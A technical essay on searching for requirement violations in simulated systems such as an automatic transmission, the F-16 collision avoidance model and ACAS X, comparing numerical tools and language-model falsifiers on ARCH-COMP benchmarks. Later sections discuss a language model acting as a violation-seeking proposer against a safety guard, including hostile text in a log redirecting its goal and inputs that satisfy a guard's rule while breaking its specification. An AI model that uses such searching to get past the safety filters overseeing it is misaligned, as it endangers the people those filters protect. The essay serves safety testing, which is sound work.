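All these methods depend on the score, and the min and max rules can make it a poor guide. Take the requirement "always, speed < 130 and gear < 6" for a car with four gears. The gear part can never fail, and its robustness is always between 2 and 5. The speed part starts at 130 and falls as the car accelerates. Since "and" takes the smaller number, a run that reaches fourth gear scores 2 whether the car peaks at 60 or at 127. Going faster doesn't change the score until the speed passes 128, just short of the limit. This is the *scale problem*, in which one quantity in a formula hides changes in another because their ranges differ.

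The same thing can happen with an "if". The requirement AT6b says that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8. Its robustness is the larger of

(peak rpm − 3,000) and (50 − peak speed in the first 8 seconds).

A run that peaks at 4,000 rpm and a speed of 45 scores 1,000. Raising the speed to 60 meets one of the two conditions for a violation, but the score stays at 1,000. The search can improve the score only by slowing the engine, which tends to slow the car as well.

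A tester could try to fix this by rescaling the signals to a common range, but Corso and colleagues note that this requires knowing the signals' ranges, which the tester may not know in advance.

ForeSee avoids the comparison. It selects one part of the formula to measure and checks the other parts only for true or false. In the gear example, suppose it selects the speed part. As long as the gear part holds, the score is 130 − speed, so every increase in speed now lowers the score. For AT6b, a run that goes above 3,000 rpm satisfies the requirement outright, so selecting the speed part gives it an infinite score. Every other run scores 50 − peak speed. The sign of the score still shows correctly whether the run violates the formula.

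The best part of the formula to measure isn't known beforehand, so ForeSee searches for it with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play Go. The formula forms a tree whose branches are its parts. In each round, ForeSee follows the branches down to a single comparison, runs a short numerical search using that comparison's score, and credits every branch on the way with the progress made. Later rounds favour branches with high credit but sometimes return to those with few visits. The numerical search is CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws a cloud of candidate inputs and repeatedly shifts and reshapes it towards the best ones.

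### Learning a map of the system, or a policy against it

Waga's tool FalCAuN tries to learn how the system works. It treats the car as a *Mealy machine*, which has a finite number of internal states and responds to each input by producing an output and moving to another state. Computer scientists have efficient methods for checking every possible run of such a machine, but the inputs have to come from a small set. For the transmission, FalCAuN allows throttle values of 0, 50 and 100 and brake values of 0 and 325, with a control point every two seconds.

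FalCAuN first builds a Mealy machine from the simulations so far and checks it against the requirement. If some run of the machine violates the requirement, FalCAuN tries the same inputs on the simulator. If the simulator also violates the requirement, the search ends. Otherwise, FalCAuN uses the new run to correct the machine. If the machine satisfies the requirement, FalCAuN looks for inputs on which the machine and the simulator disagree. Waga added robustness, a measure of how far a run is from violating the requirement, to guide this step. If the simulator can violate the requirement and the machine cannot, they must disagree on the violating input, so the search favors inputs with low robustness. When it finds no disagreement, FalCAuN reports that the system satisfies the requirement, which Waga concedes is not always correct.

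The learned machine does not depend on the requirement, so the tool can reuse it to check the next requirement. This reuse would suit a guard with dozens of rules.

Reinforcement learning chooses the input one step at a time, while annealing chooses the inputs for a whole run in advance. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learning agent observes the car's state at each time step and picks the next input, the simulator moves forward, and the agent receives a reward. If the finished run violates the requirement, the search ends. Otherwise the agent starts another run with what it has learned. Of these methods, this is the closest to an optimizing proposer facing a real filter, because such a proposer can also react to each of the filter's answers before making its next proposal.

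Rewards are hard to design because robustness often depends on a single moment. In AT1 it depends on the moment of peak speed, so it is of little use in judging whether the throttle setting at 4 seconds was a good choice. CRLFal, a new tool in 2026, computes after every step how much the behaviour so far contributes to a violation, and uses that as the reward. One neural network chooses the inputs and a second estimates how much reward will follow from them.

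### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify models of physical systems, has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents results for eight tools. Besides the transmission, the models include a pacemaker, a line of cars following one another and an F-16 collision-avoidance system.

Each tool tries to falsify each requirement ten times, because most of the algorithms involve chance, and each trial may use at most 1,500 simulations. The report gives the *falsification rate*, which is the number of trials that found a counterexample, and the mean number of simulations in those trials. The developers ran their tools on their own machines and submitted the inputs they found. Where the validation software supported the model, Tanmay Khandait replayed the inputs and checked that they stayed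 within the permitted ranges and violated the requirement.

FalCAuN checks signals only at separate moments, and validation rejected some of its counterexamples on the line of cars. On a fuel-control model, where the throttle angle has to stay below 61.2 degrees, the validator rejected inputs from ARIsTEO because they were exactly 61.2. The original inputs were just below the limit, but the file format had rounded them up.

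The competition has two input formats. In the free format, developers choose the control points and how to join them. In the fixed format, throttle and brake stay constant between jumps, which for the transmission are at least five seconds apart.

### Random search against the tools

The comparison also includes two more requirements, AT2 and AT51. Under AT2, the engine must stay below 4,750 rpm for the first 10 seconds. Under AT51, whenever the transmission shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. "Random" means uniform random sampling with no guidance from robustness. ATheNA is simulated annealing with hints from its developers, and ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimization.

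| Format | Search | AT1 | AT2 | AT51 | AT6b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Random | 0 | 10 (7.6) | 1 (923) | 10 (251.3) |
| Free | ATheNA | 0 | 10 (179.2) | 5 (390.2) | 8 (280.0) |
| Free | ConBO-LS | 0 | 10 (9.7) | 0 | 9 (544.6) |
| Free | ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (17.2) | 0 | 0 |
| Free | FalCAuN | 10 (448) | 10 (128) | no result | 0 |
| Fixed | Random | 0 | 10 (18.8) | 10 (20.5) | 10 (472.2) |
| Fixed | ATheNA | 0 | 10 (83.4) | 10 (85.9) | 9 (293.6) |
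| Fixed | ConBO-LS | 5 (1,131.7) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (10.1) | 6 (782.2) |
| Fixed | ARIsTEO | 0 | 10 (22.2) | 10 (13.5) | 4 (981.8) |
| Fixed | FlexiFal | no result | 10 (64.0) | 10 (77.5) | 10 (265.0) |
| Fixed | ForeSee | 8 (472.6) | 7 (52.4) | 10 (34.0) | 10 (252.4) |
| Fixed | CRLFal | 10 (30.7) | 10 (20.7) | 10 (40.7) | 10 (53.3) |

The table omits GLLMPro, which gets its candidate inputs from a language model. It also differs from the published tables in one respect. Khandait and colleagues print results for CRLFal and FlexiFal under both formats, but state that they ran only in the fixed format and that the free-format entries are copies. ForeSee's transmission figures are also identical in both formats, and its developers describe using only inputs that stay constant between jumps.

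This matters most for AT51. In the format that CRLFal used, random search matched CRLFal's ten successes out of ten, and in about half as many simulations. The published free-format table compares those ten successes with only one for random search. Changing the format improved random search's results far more than any change of algorithm did. AT51 needs the gears to change in quick succession, and sudden jumps in throttle and brake probably cause that more easily than smooth curves do.

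AT2 is easy to violate. Random search needed 7.6 simulations on average in the free format, so roughly one random input in eight violates the requirement, and no tool in that format was faster. ConBO-LS averaged 9.7, but it begins every search by sampling 100 points before using its statistical model, so Bayesian optimization had little to do with that result. ForeSee failed in three of ten trials. AT2 contains only one comparison, which leaves ForeSee's tree search with no choices to make, so the failures came from CMA-ES. Presumably its candidates sometimes settled in a region where small changes no longer helped, which cannot happen with random search.

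Small differences between the means are weak evidence that one method is better than another. When each random input has the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of simulations needed is about equal to the mean. For random search on AT51 in the fixed format, the mean is 20.5 with a standard error of about 6, so ARIsTEO's lower mean of 13.5 could easily be luck.

On AT1, random search found no violations in 15,000 simulations in either format. Full throttle with no braking gets the car only to about 120.2, so every violating input has to be close to that extreme. If five of the ten numbers must each fall in the right tenth of their range, one random input in 100,000 works, and 15,000 tries will all miss 86% of the time. ATheNA also failed in all 20 trials, even with a sensible hint to keep the throttle high and the brake low, which its developers had worked out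 by studying the model. FalCAuN chooses from a short list of inputs that includes exactly full throttle and zero brake, and it succeeded every time.

AT6b gives the best evidence for guided search, but also some evidence against it. In the fixed format, CRLFal needed about a ninth as many simulations as random search, and ForeSee and FlexiFal needed roughly half as many, though FlexiFal's figure has no validation. ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS did worse than random search in both formats, in ConBO-LS's case partly because it had to spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all ten transmission requirements.

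FReaK, a strong competitor that took part in 2025, was also missing in 2026. It fits a surrogate that is linear in suitably chosen variables, then solves directly for the run with the lowest robustness. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it succeeded in all ten trials on each of these four requirements in the free format, averaging between 2.1 and 8.7 simulations per requirement. ARIsTEO's poor results on AT51 and AT6b are therefore better evidence about its particular surrogate than about surrogates in general.

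Khandait and colleagues find that no tool has a clear advantage over all the others, and they advise engineers to choose according to their needs. Some tools covered only part of the benchmark, and some needed tuning for each experiment, which the simulation counts do not reflect. ATheNA's developers reverse-engineered the model to write their hints. FlexiFal's developers chose the size of its initial data set by trial and error, aiming for the smallest that still led to a counterexample.

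## Language models that search for violations

The numerical methods above treat a throttle setting as a number between 0 and 100, so only trial and error can show that raising it makes the car go faster. A language model can draw on what it learned about cars in training. In 2026 two research groups made use of this by employing a language model as a violation-seeking proposer, asking it to break a requirement and letting it choose the inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built LLM-Falsifier, and Ali Kaya and Ivan Porres of Åbo Akademi University entered a tool called GLLMPro in ARCH-COMP 2026.

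### How LLM-Falsifier works

For the transmission, the search runs as follows:

1. A parser reads the names and ranges of the inputs from the simulator's files and the name of the output from the STL formula.
2. A program writes a prompt that asks for inputs with negative robustness. The prompt includes the formula, the meaning of each number ("throttle level at 0 seconds") and a history of earlier attempts, which is empty at first.
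3. The model replies with one list of ten numbers.
4. The simulator runs that input and a monitor computes the robustness.
5. If the robustness is negative, the search ends. Otherwise the program adds the attempt to the history and returns to step 2.

Each entry in the history has the ten numbers, the robustness, the speed at several moments in the run, and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness. The prompt keeps only the ten most recent attempts, so the best attempt so far can drop out of the prompt during a long search.

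LLM-Falsifier adapts Optimization by PROmpting, an earlier technique in which a model suggests several candidates per round and the prompt keeps only the best. LLM-Falsifier instead generates one candidate at a time because each must be simulated. It also uses no random starting samples, so the first simulation tests a candidate the model proposed.

### Critical times

In the near miss described earlier, the car's speed peaked at the end of the 20-second window, so the critical time is 20 seconds. The history entry shows that the robustness of 0.419 comes from a speed of 119.6 at that time. A reader can infer that the car was still accelerating when the window closed and needed more throttle shortly before.

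The rules for finding the critical time follow the rules for robustness. For "A and B", it is the critical time of whichever part has the lower robustness. For "always", it comes from the moment when robustness is lowest, and for "eventually", from the moment when robustness is highest. "Not" leaves the critical time unchanged.

Nested formulas need more care. Suppose that at every moment from 0 to 10 seconds, a signal *x* must reach at least 0 at some point between 1 and 3 seconds later. In Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' example, the worst starting moment is 2 seconds, because the window that follows it, from 3 to 5 seconds, has the lowest maximum value of *x*. That maximum is 0.6, at 3 seconds, so the robustness is 0.6. The critical time is 3 seconds because changing *x* there changes the robustness. Lowering *x* slightly at that time reduces the robustness to 0.54.

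Critical times could also help with the scale problem. In the AT6b run that peaked at 4,000 rpm, the critical time is the moment of peak engine speed. A model given that time can infer that engine speed is masking any progress on the car's speed.

### Fourteen first places and four complete failures

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested LLM-Falsifier on 21 ARCH-COMP requirements in the free format, with ten runs each. They used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort and, to save money, allowed at most 100 simulations per run, compared with 1,500 for the competition's tools. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs, then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier ranked first on 14 requirements, including two ties with FReaK, when compared with the 2025 competition results.

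It found a violation with the first simulation in every run on six requirements: AT1, AT2, two on the line of cars, one on a neural network that positions a magnet, and one on the F-16. A numerical optimizer could do this only by luck, because it has no information before its first simulation. The GPT-5 models' full reasoning was not available, but the open model gpt-oss-20b also found a violation of AT1 on its first attempt in one run, after writing "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

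AT6b is a better test of reasoning because the car has to gain speed while the engine stays slow. LLM-Falsifier needed 4.7 simulations on average, compared with 6.2 for FReaK and 251.3 for random search. On a requirement that all four gaps in the line of cars stay above 7.5, it needed 9.0 simulations, compared with 110.5 for FReaK.

It failed in all ten runs on four requirements:

- AT51, the requirement about staying in first gear.
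- AT54, the same requirement for fourth gear.
- A version of the magnet requirement that tolerates a larger position error and is therefore harder to violate.
- A requirement that the pressure in a steam condenser stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds.

The limit of 100 simulations doesn't explain these failures very well. FReaK violated all four requirements in every run, with averages from 2.4 to 45.1 simulations. For the two gear requirements, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failures to the robustness score. Gears are whole numbers, so the score stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 and doesn't show which direction is better. They also suggest that the method is weaker where signal names reveal less about cause and effect, which may apply to the magnet and the condenser.

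LLM-Falsifier did almost as badly on the ordinary magnet requirement, where it was much worse than unguided random search. It found a violation in one run of ten, after 97 simulations, whereas random search found one in all ten runs, after an average of 38.6 simulations. If every random input has the same chance of violating the requirement, about 93% of random searches would find a violation within 100 simulations.

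### What the model needs to see

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran four versions of the prompt to find out which information helps. The first lists the inputs by number and gives only the robustness of earlier attempts. The second adds the signal names and the formula, the third adds the output values, and the fourth adds critical times. They used gpt-5-nano, a cheaper model, at low reasoning effort, so these results don't directly explain those of gpt-5-mini. The table gives successful runs out of ten, with the mean number of simulations in brackets. The CC requirements concern the line of cars.

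| Prompt | AT1 | AT2 | AT6b | CC1 | CC4 | CC5 | Magnet, easier case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.5) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (11.4) | 0 | 10 (12.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| + names and formula | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.0) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (1.0) | 3 (32.0) | 5 (59.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| + outputs | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (1.1) | 3 (50.0) | 4 (49.5) | 10 (1.0) |
| + critical times | 10 (1.2) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (9.3) | 10 (1.0) | 0 | 7 (29.0) | 10 (1.0) |

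Names and formulas made the biggest difference on AT1 and CC1, where common sense about cars is nearly enough to find a violation. On AT6b the output values mattered more, probably because the model has to balance two signals and needs the values of both. The evidence that critical times help is weaker. Including them coincided with a modest improvement on AT6b and the loss of all three successes on CC4, and with ten runs per cell, either change could be due to chance.

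Meaning can't fully explain the results, though. The model violated the easier magnet requirement on its first attempt even when the prompt contained no names and no formula, while random search in the same format never did. I suspect the model starts with something simple, such as setting every input to its maximum or midpoint, and this happens to work. Starting this way would also help on AT1, where full throttle with no braking is enough to cause a violation.

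For CC5, a nested "if" about the distances between two pairs of cars, adding names and the formula instead cut the successes from ten to five. Perhaps the model kept relying on a plausible but wrong account of how the cars react.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also compared three models on the full prompt. The strongest, gpt-5-mini, usually needed the fewest simulations, but it ran at high reasoning effort while the others ran at low, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of reasoning effort. It also took 81.8 seconds per attempt on the transmission, compared with 4.4 seconds for gpt-oss-20b. Using the slower model to reduce the number of simulations makes sense when each one takes an hour, but not when it takes a second.

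### GLLMPro and its guard

GLLMPro runs a similar loop with OpenAI's larger GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. According to Khandait and colleagues, its prompt contains the requirement, a description of the inputs and outputs, and the robustness of earlier tests. The model returns up to eight candidates at a time, each with a short reason and the earlier test it builds on, so that engineers can later see whether the search was exploring or refining.

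A small guard between the model and the simulator discards and logs candidates that are malformed, break the input limits or repeat an earlier test. It is a filter in the same sense as the pump's, although it protects a simulation budget instead of a patient. It compares numbers to 14 digits when checking for repeats, so a throttle of 50.000001 counts as different from 50, and a model could still waste the budget on near copies. Discarded candidates don't count towards the 1,500 simulations, so the published figures understate how many proposals the model made.

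GLLMPro used the fixed format and LLM-Falsifier used the free format, so the table includes random search results in each format for comparison. LLM-Falsifier had at most 100 simulations per run, and the others had 1,500.

| Requirement | LLM-Falsifier, free | Random, free | GLLMPro, fixed | Random, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 10 (1.0) | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| AT51 | 0 | 1 (923) | 10 (36.4) | 10 (20.5) |
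| AT54 | 0 | 3 (932) | 10 (161) | 10 (47.9) |
| AT6b | 10 (4.7) | 10 (251.3) | 9 (316.7) | 10 (472.2) |
| Magnet | 1 (97.0) | 10 (38.6) | 10 (158.2) | 10 (277.2) |
| Magnet, larger error allowed | 0 | 0 | 10 (170.1) | no figure |
| CC1 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (10.4) | 10 (2.4) | 10 (16.4) |
| CC5 | 10 (17.1) | 10 (28.5) | 7 (250.9) | 10 (37.4) |

GLLMPro again did best where the requirement makes a violating input almost obvious. One fuel-control requirement limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after the throttle angle jumps from below 8.8 degrees to above 40, or back. Random search never found a violation, while GLLMPro needed 1.3 simulations on average to find one, presumably because the formula describes the jump to try. On a pacemaker whose only input is a rate setting, GLLMPro succeeded in ten runs, averaging 4.8 simulations, and random search succeeded in six, averaging 575.8.

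It found violations of both gear requirements, but random search in that format found them faster. On CC5, it failed to find a violation in three of ten runs of 1,500 simulations each, whereas random search finds one in about 37 simulations. Together with the prompt experiment, this is fairly good evidence that a language model's expectations can hinder its search on CC5.

GLLMPro was also far slower than LLM-Falsifier on AT6b, despite using a larger model. The fixed format partly explains this, because random search also needed more simulations with it. The prompt may matter more, because GLLMPro's history included scores but not output values, the information that helped gpt-5-nano most on this requirement.

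### Good guesses and weak searching

These results suggest that the proposer makes excellent first guesses but searches less well afterwards. Experiments on other optimization problems mostly show the same pattern. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three language models mathematical functions to minimise, showing them only the permitted range and their own earlier attempts. On five-dimensional test functions, the evolution strategy CMA-ES beat the models on 35 of 48 problems on average. The models tended to propose points close to the best one so far and explored little of the range. They did much better on functions with many good low points, winning 82 of 100, because almost any downhill path led to one.

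*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) likewise reports that the first round of proposals produced most of the improvement on every task, and that the same prior knowledge limited improvement in later rounds.

In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) found that a language model used the scores from its earlier attempts, though their experiment can't show that it used them well. The model chose settings for retraining a neural network that predicts physical systems, and its median first proposal beat 91.7% of random ones. Chan and Mora Jimenez then shuffled the scores among its earlier attempts and asked for the next proposal again. In all 18 searches, this changed the proposal more than rewriting the same scores in another notation did.

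A tester could combine a language model with a numerical search method. Redko and colleagues tried a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes points, the language model may override them, and CMA-ES learns from the results. On average, the hybrid beat the language model alone on 38 of the 48 five-dimensional problems. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest a similar approach for falsification, in which the language model explores and a numerical method makes fine adjustments.

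### The same model in two roles

A model asked to drive smoothly would have little reason to hold the throttle fully open for 20 seconds. When gpt-5-mini was asked to break AT1, it found a violating input on its first attempt in all ten runs. A model that knows more throttle means more speed can use that knowledge to drive sensibly or to break the limit. A long trial without violations by a cooperative model is therefore poor evidence of what the same model would do if its instructions changed, or if hostile text in a log file gave it a different goal.

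The cooperative side of this contrast is inferred, because neither group ran its model as an ordinary driver. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing both sides, since they ran both ordinary and hostile scripts through their ion-trap filter.

A model that runs the pump for a patient in moderate pain may never approach 30 mL. But a tester can edit the prompt to give the same model the guard's rule and the pharmacists' specification, and ask for a schedule that satisfies the rule but violates the specification. The model would probably suggest heavy dosing on both sides of 11:00 straight away. It would need only ordinary reading comprehension to understand "clock hour" and "any 60 minutes".

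The search could be harder against a real guard than in these benchmarks. The simulated machines had no safety filter, so nothing blocked a dangerous input. The models also received the exact requirement and a numerical score after every run. Someone probing a deployed guard may see only refusals, which don't show how close a proposal came to violating the requirement, although a tester with access to the system can compute the score separately. And a search aimed at one written requirement can't be expected to find violations of an unwritten one.

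All four models in the two projects were OpenAI models from 2025. Newer models would probably do better, so I would not treat the failures on AT51 or the steam condenser as lasting limits.

Familiarity with the benchmarks is harder to rule out. The transmission model and its requirements have been public for about a decade, and the language models may have seen them, or even inputs that violate the requirements, during training. Neither group reports a test for this. The prompt experiment can't settle it, because the words "throttle", "brake" and "speed ≤ 120" would help a model that remembers the benchmark as much as one that understands cars. Familiarity hardly matters for AT1, since anyone would try full throttle. For the harder requirements, a tester could keep the names but change the simulator so that the published violating inputs no longer work, then see whether the language model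 still finds a violation as quickly.

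## Aircraft collision avoidance under search

Two of the systems that researchers have searched for violations are themselves safety systems. One is a simulated version of the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which flies the aircraft out of a dive. The other is ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Any violation counted as a success in the F-16 search, while the researchers testing ACAS X looked for the violation most likely to occur in real traffic.

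### Recovering an F-16 from a dive

*Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers* (Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the F-16 with 16 changing quantities, such as airspeed, roll angle and engine power. After a short delay, its recovery logic rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity until the nose is above the horizon, and returns control to the pilot. The roll has to come first because the wings of a banked aircraft pull it sideways as well as up.

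The ARCH-COMP version requires the altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds, so a run's robustness is its lowest altitude in that time. The search controls only the aircraft's initial attitude, not its throttle or stick. It can choose a roll of 36 to 51 degrees, a pitch of 63 to 72 degrees below the horizon, and a compass heading within a 45-degree range. Heading should make no difference because the model assumes flat ground, so in practice the search varies only roll and pitch.

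The aircraft has little time to recover. One of the original paper's standard starting conditions puts it at 3,600 feet, moving at 540 feet per second with its nose 72 degrees down. It loses about 514 feet of altitude every second and would hit the ground in seven seconds if it kept descending at that rate.

Of the monitor, intervention scheme and fallback described earlier, the benchmark tests only the fallback. It has no monitor to determine when a recovery should begin, so a counterexample shows that this recovery fails from a particular state, but not that a pilot or controller could reach that state with a working monitor switched on. Heidlauf and colleagues suggest mapping the boundary between states where recovery works and states where it fails, then using it to trigger the recovery in flight. Failed recoveries would be useful data for mapping that boundary.

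### What the searches found

The best tools needed almost no search. In the 2025 competition, FReaK matched LLM-Falsifier by violating the requirement with its first simulation in all ten runs. ConBO-LS, the Bayesian method from the transmission tests, also succeeded in all ten runs but averaged 123 simulations. The other successful entries in the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues averaged between 46 and 389.

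Language skills probably explain little of LLM-Falsifier's success. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran gpt-5-nano with their numbers-only prompt, it still succeeded in every run and averaged 3.3 simulations, compared with 3.2 with the full prompt. A simpler explanation is that the violations lie at the edge of the permitted range, so a model that tries extreme values soon finds them. The hint that ATheNA's developers wrote for this benchmark supports this explanation, since it is to seek the largest roll and the steepest dive. A tester who started with the corners of the range might do as well as any of these tools.

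It is hard to say how random search compares. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) state in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* that they did not assess it on this benchmark. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues take their comparison figures from that competition, yet their table lists random search with zero successes. That zero looks like a missing result rather than a failure.

The 100 points that ConBO-LS samples at the start give a rough estimate of how often sampled points violate the requirement. ConBO-LS needed a median of 125 simulations to find a violation, so at least half of its runs found none in those 100 points. If every point has the same chance of violating the requirement, that chance is probably about 0.7% or less. Random search would almost always succeed within the competition's 1,500 simulations if the chance were 0.7%, but it would usually fail if the chance were 0.01%.

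The published results are also hard to reconcile. FReaK normally begins with a random simulation, but ten random first attempts would not all find violations this rare, so it must have started from a chosen point or used a different set-up. Part-X, which also estimates the share of inputs that violate a requirement, found no violation in ten runs and put the upper bound on that share at zero. The competition's validation software does not support the F-16 model, so nobody has independently replayed the counterexamples.

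### The system on real aircraft

None of this is evidence about the system that F-16 pilots fly with. Heidlauf and colleagues state that their code and recovery logic have no connection to the real system's code or methods. The real system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It scans the ground around the aircraft's projected path and starts a recovery at the last instant. The benchmark has flat ground and no map.

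The real system has a good record. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 (*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*). Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots (*Auto GCAS*). Neither count is dated, so they may differ because one is newer.

Those pilots had lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. None was trying to hit the ground, so the record is strong evidence about cooperative proposers that fail, but much weaker evidence about a controller that searches for a dive the system would catch too late.

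### ACAS X and the near mid-air collision

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and issues *resolution advisories*, instructions such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" or "do not descend", usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The version of ACAS X that the researchers tested gives only vertical instructions. It also sends messages to other equipped aircraft so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend.

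In aircraft collision avoidance, a failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment, whether or not they touch.

ACAS X acts as a safety filter in the simulations because the simulated pilots always obey its advisories, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one. Once a pilot responds, the advisory replaces the vertical part of the pilot's command, but the pilot still controls turning and speed. In a real cockpit, ACAS X is not strictly a safety filter, because the pilot carries out the advisory and can ignore it.

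RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018 as the successor to an older system called TCAS. In a simulation of 75 million encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred in about 3.6 of every 10,000 encounters with ACAS X and 4.4 with TCAS. On another set of encounters, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. The searches described below tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development.

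### How adaptive stress testing works

Random simulation is a slow way to study failures this rare. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced a search for the most likely path to such a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the full method and results.

The method treats an encounter as a *sequential decision problem*, a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next. The simulator runs for up to 50 one-second steps, and at each step the pilots may change their speed, turn or climb. An ordinary simulation draws those changes at random from a *traffic model* fitted to a large body of radar data from US airspace, whereas adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to choose them.

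The Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state is hidden, so the search algorithm cannot save a situation and reload it later. Instead, it controls the encounter indirectly by picking a *seed* for each second, a number that fixes what the random number generator will produce during that second. The same list of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the algorithm can return to any moment by replaying the list from the start.

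The algorithm receives a reward for each run, made up of three parts:

- If the run ends in a near mid-air collision, it earns a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses an amount equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- At every earlier step, it earns log *p*, where *p* is how likely the traffic model makes that second's events.

The second part serves as the robustness measure. The third part penalizes unlikely events by adding the logarithms of their likelihoods. This is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the sum ranks whole encounters by how likely they are. For example, a route to a collision that needs one 1-in-1,000 event and nine events with a chance of one half totals −6.9 − (9 × 0.69), or about −13.1. A route that needs ten 1-in-10 events totals −23.0. The first route scores higher despite its one very rare event because it is about 20,000 times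 as likely overall. With a large enough bonus, the algorithm will first search for any collision and then for a likelier one. Once the aircraft are inside the 500- and 100-foot limits, a closer pass adds nothing to the reward.

To choose the seeds, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which ForeSee applies to the parts of a formula. Here the tree's branches are successive seconds of flight. Each round has four stages:

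1. Start at the beginning of the encounter and follow seeds already in the tree. At each second, pick the one with the highest average reward plus a bonus for having few visits.
2. Now and then, add a new random seed instead. The number of seeds allowed at any point grows with its visits, reaching about 25 after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a point that is new to the tree, finish the encounter with random seeds.
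4. Use the run's reward to update the average for every seed followed in the tree.

The algorithm returns the best encounter it has seen after a set number of rounds, which was 2,000 in the tests with two aircraft. Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random simulation on a laptop, giving both the same computing time on 100 starting situations. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit rose, while random simulation found none at any limit they tried.

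### The failures in ACAS X and TCAS

Lee and colleagues also ran a *differential* version, which looks for encounters where one system fails and the other does not. It simulates both systems with the same seeds, and rewards a collision in the first and penalizes one in the second. For each starting situation it kept the ten best encounters, while the ordinary version kept one.

| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions | Starts that led to one |
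|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

An algorithm controlling both pilots could steer the aircraft into a collision from 18 of the 100 starts. This does not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. For the other 82 starts, there may be no route to a collision, or the search may have missed it.

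Many of the two-aircraft failures came from timing. In one, ACAS X issued a climb advisory to the first aircraft. During the five seconds before its pilot responded, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft began its climb from below the other and flew towards it. ACAS X later reversed the advisory, but the pilot's delay again made the change too late. This is close to a temporal gap, because the advisory no longer suited the situation by the time the pilot followed it.

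Other failures involved fast turns, which an advisory about climbing cannot prevent. In some, an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated vertically towards another as they were about to pass. In others, a pilot used the response delay to fly against the advisory before obeying it. ACAS X seemed to handle most of these pilots and to fail only when they flew against the advisory very aggressively. Most failures had several causes.

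The three-aircraft tests exposed a failure in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. The system works in pairs, using a message to assign one aircraft to go up and the other down. When one aircraft gets conflicting messages from the other two, it stays level and they fly around it. In rare cases, all three aircraft get conflicting messages. They then all receive the same instruction, gain no vertical separation and keep closing on one another. This failure appears only when three pairs overlap, even though each pair coordinates as designed. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

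The differential tests also revealed drawbacks to ACAS X's improvements. It alerts later than TCAS, which reduces needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, TCAS issued no alert and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast to do so before they crossed in altitude. It then issued stronger advisories in the same direction, which brought the aircraft back toward each other.

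TCAS had more trouble with reversals. In one nearly head-on encounter, it issued advisories just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed them. With the pilots' delays, the aircraft crossed three times and came too close on the third.

Lee and colleagues point out that TCAS had 39% more failures than ACAS X, in line with earlier random simulations. The number of starts is a fairer measure, because the ten encounters kept from one start may be near copies. By that measure TCAS did worse, 22 to 10. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20. The millions of random encounters are therefore much better evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. The search is more useful for showing how each system fails.

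### Any failure or the likeliest one

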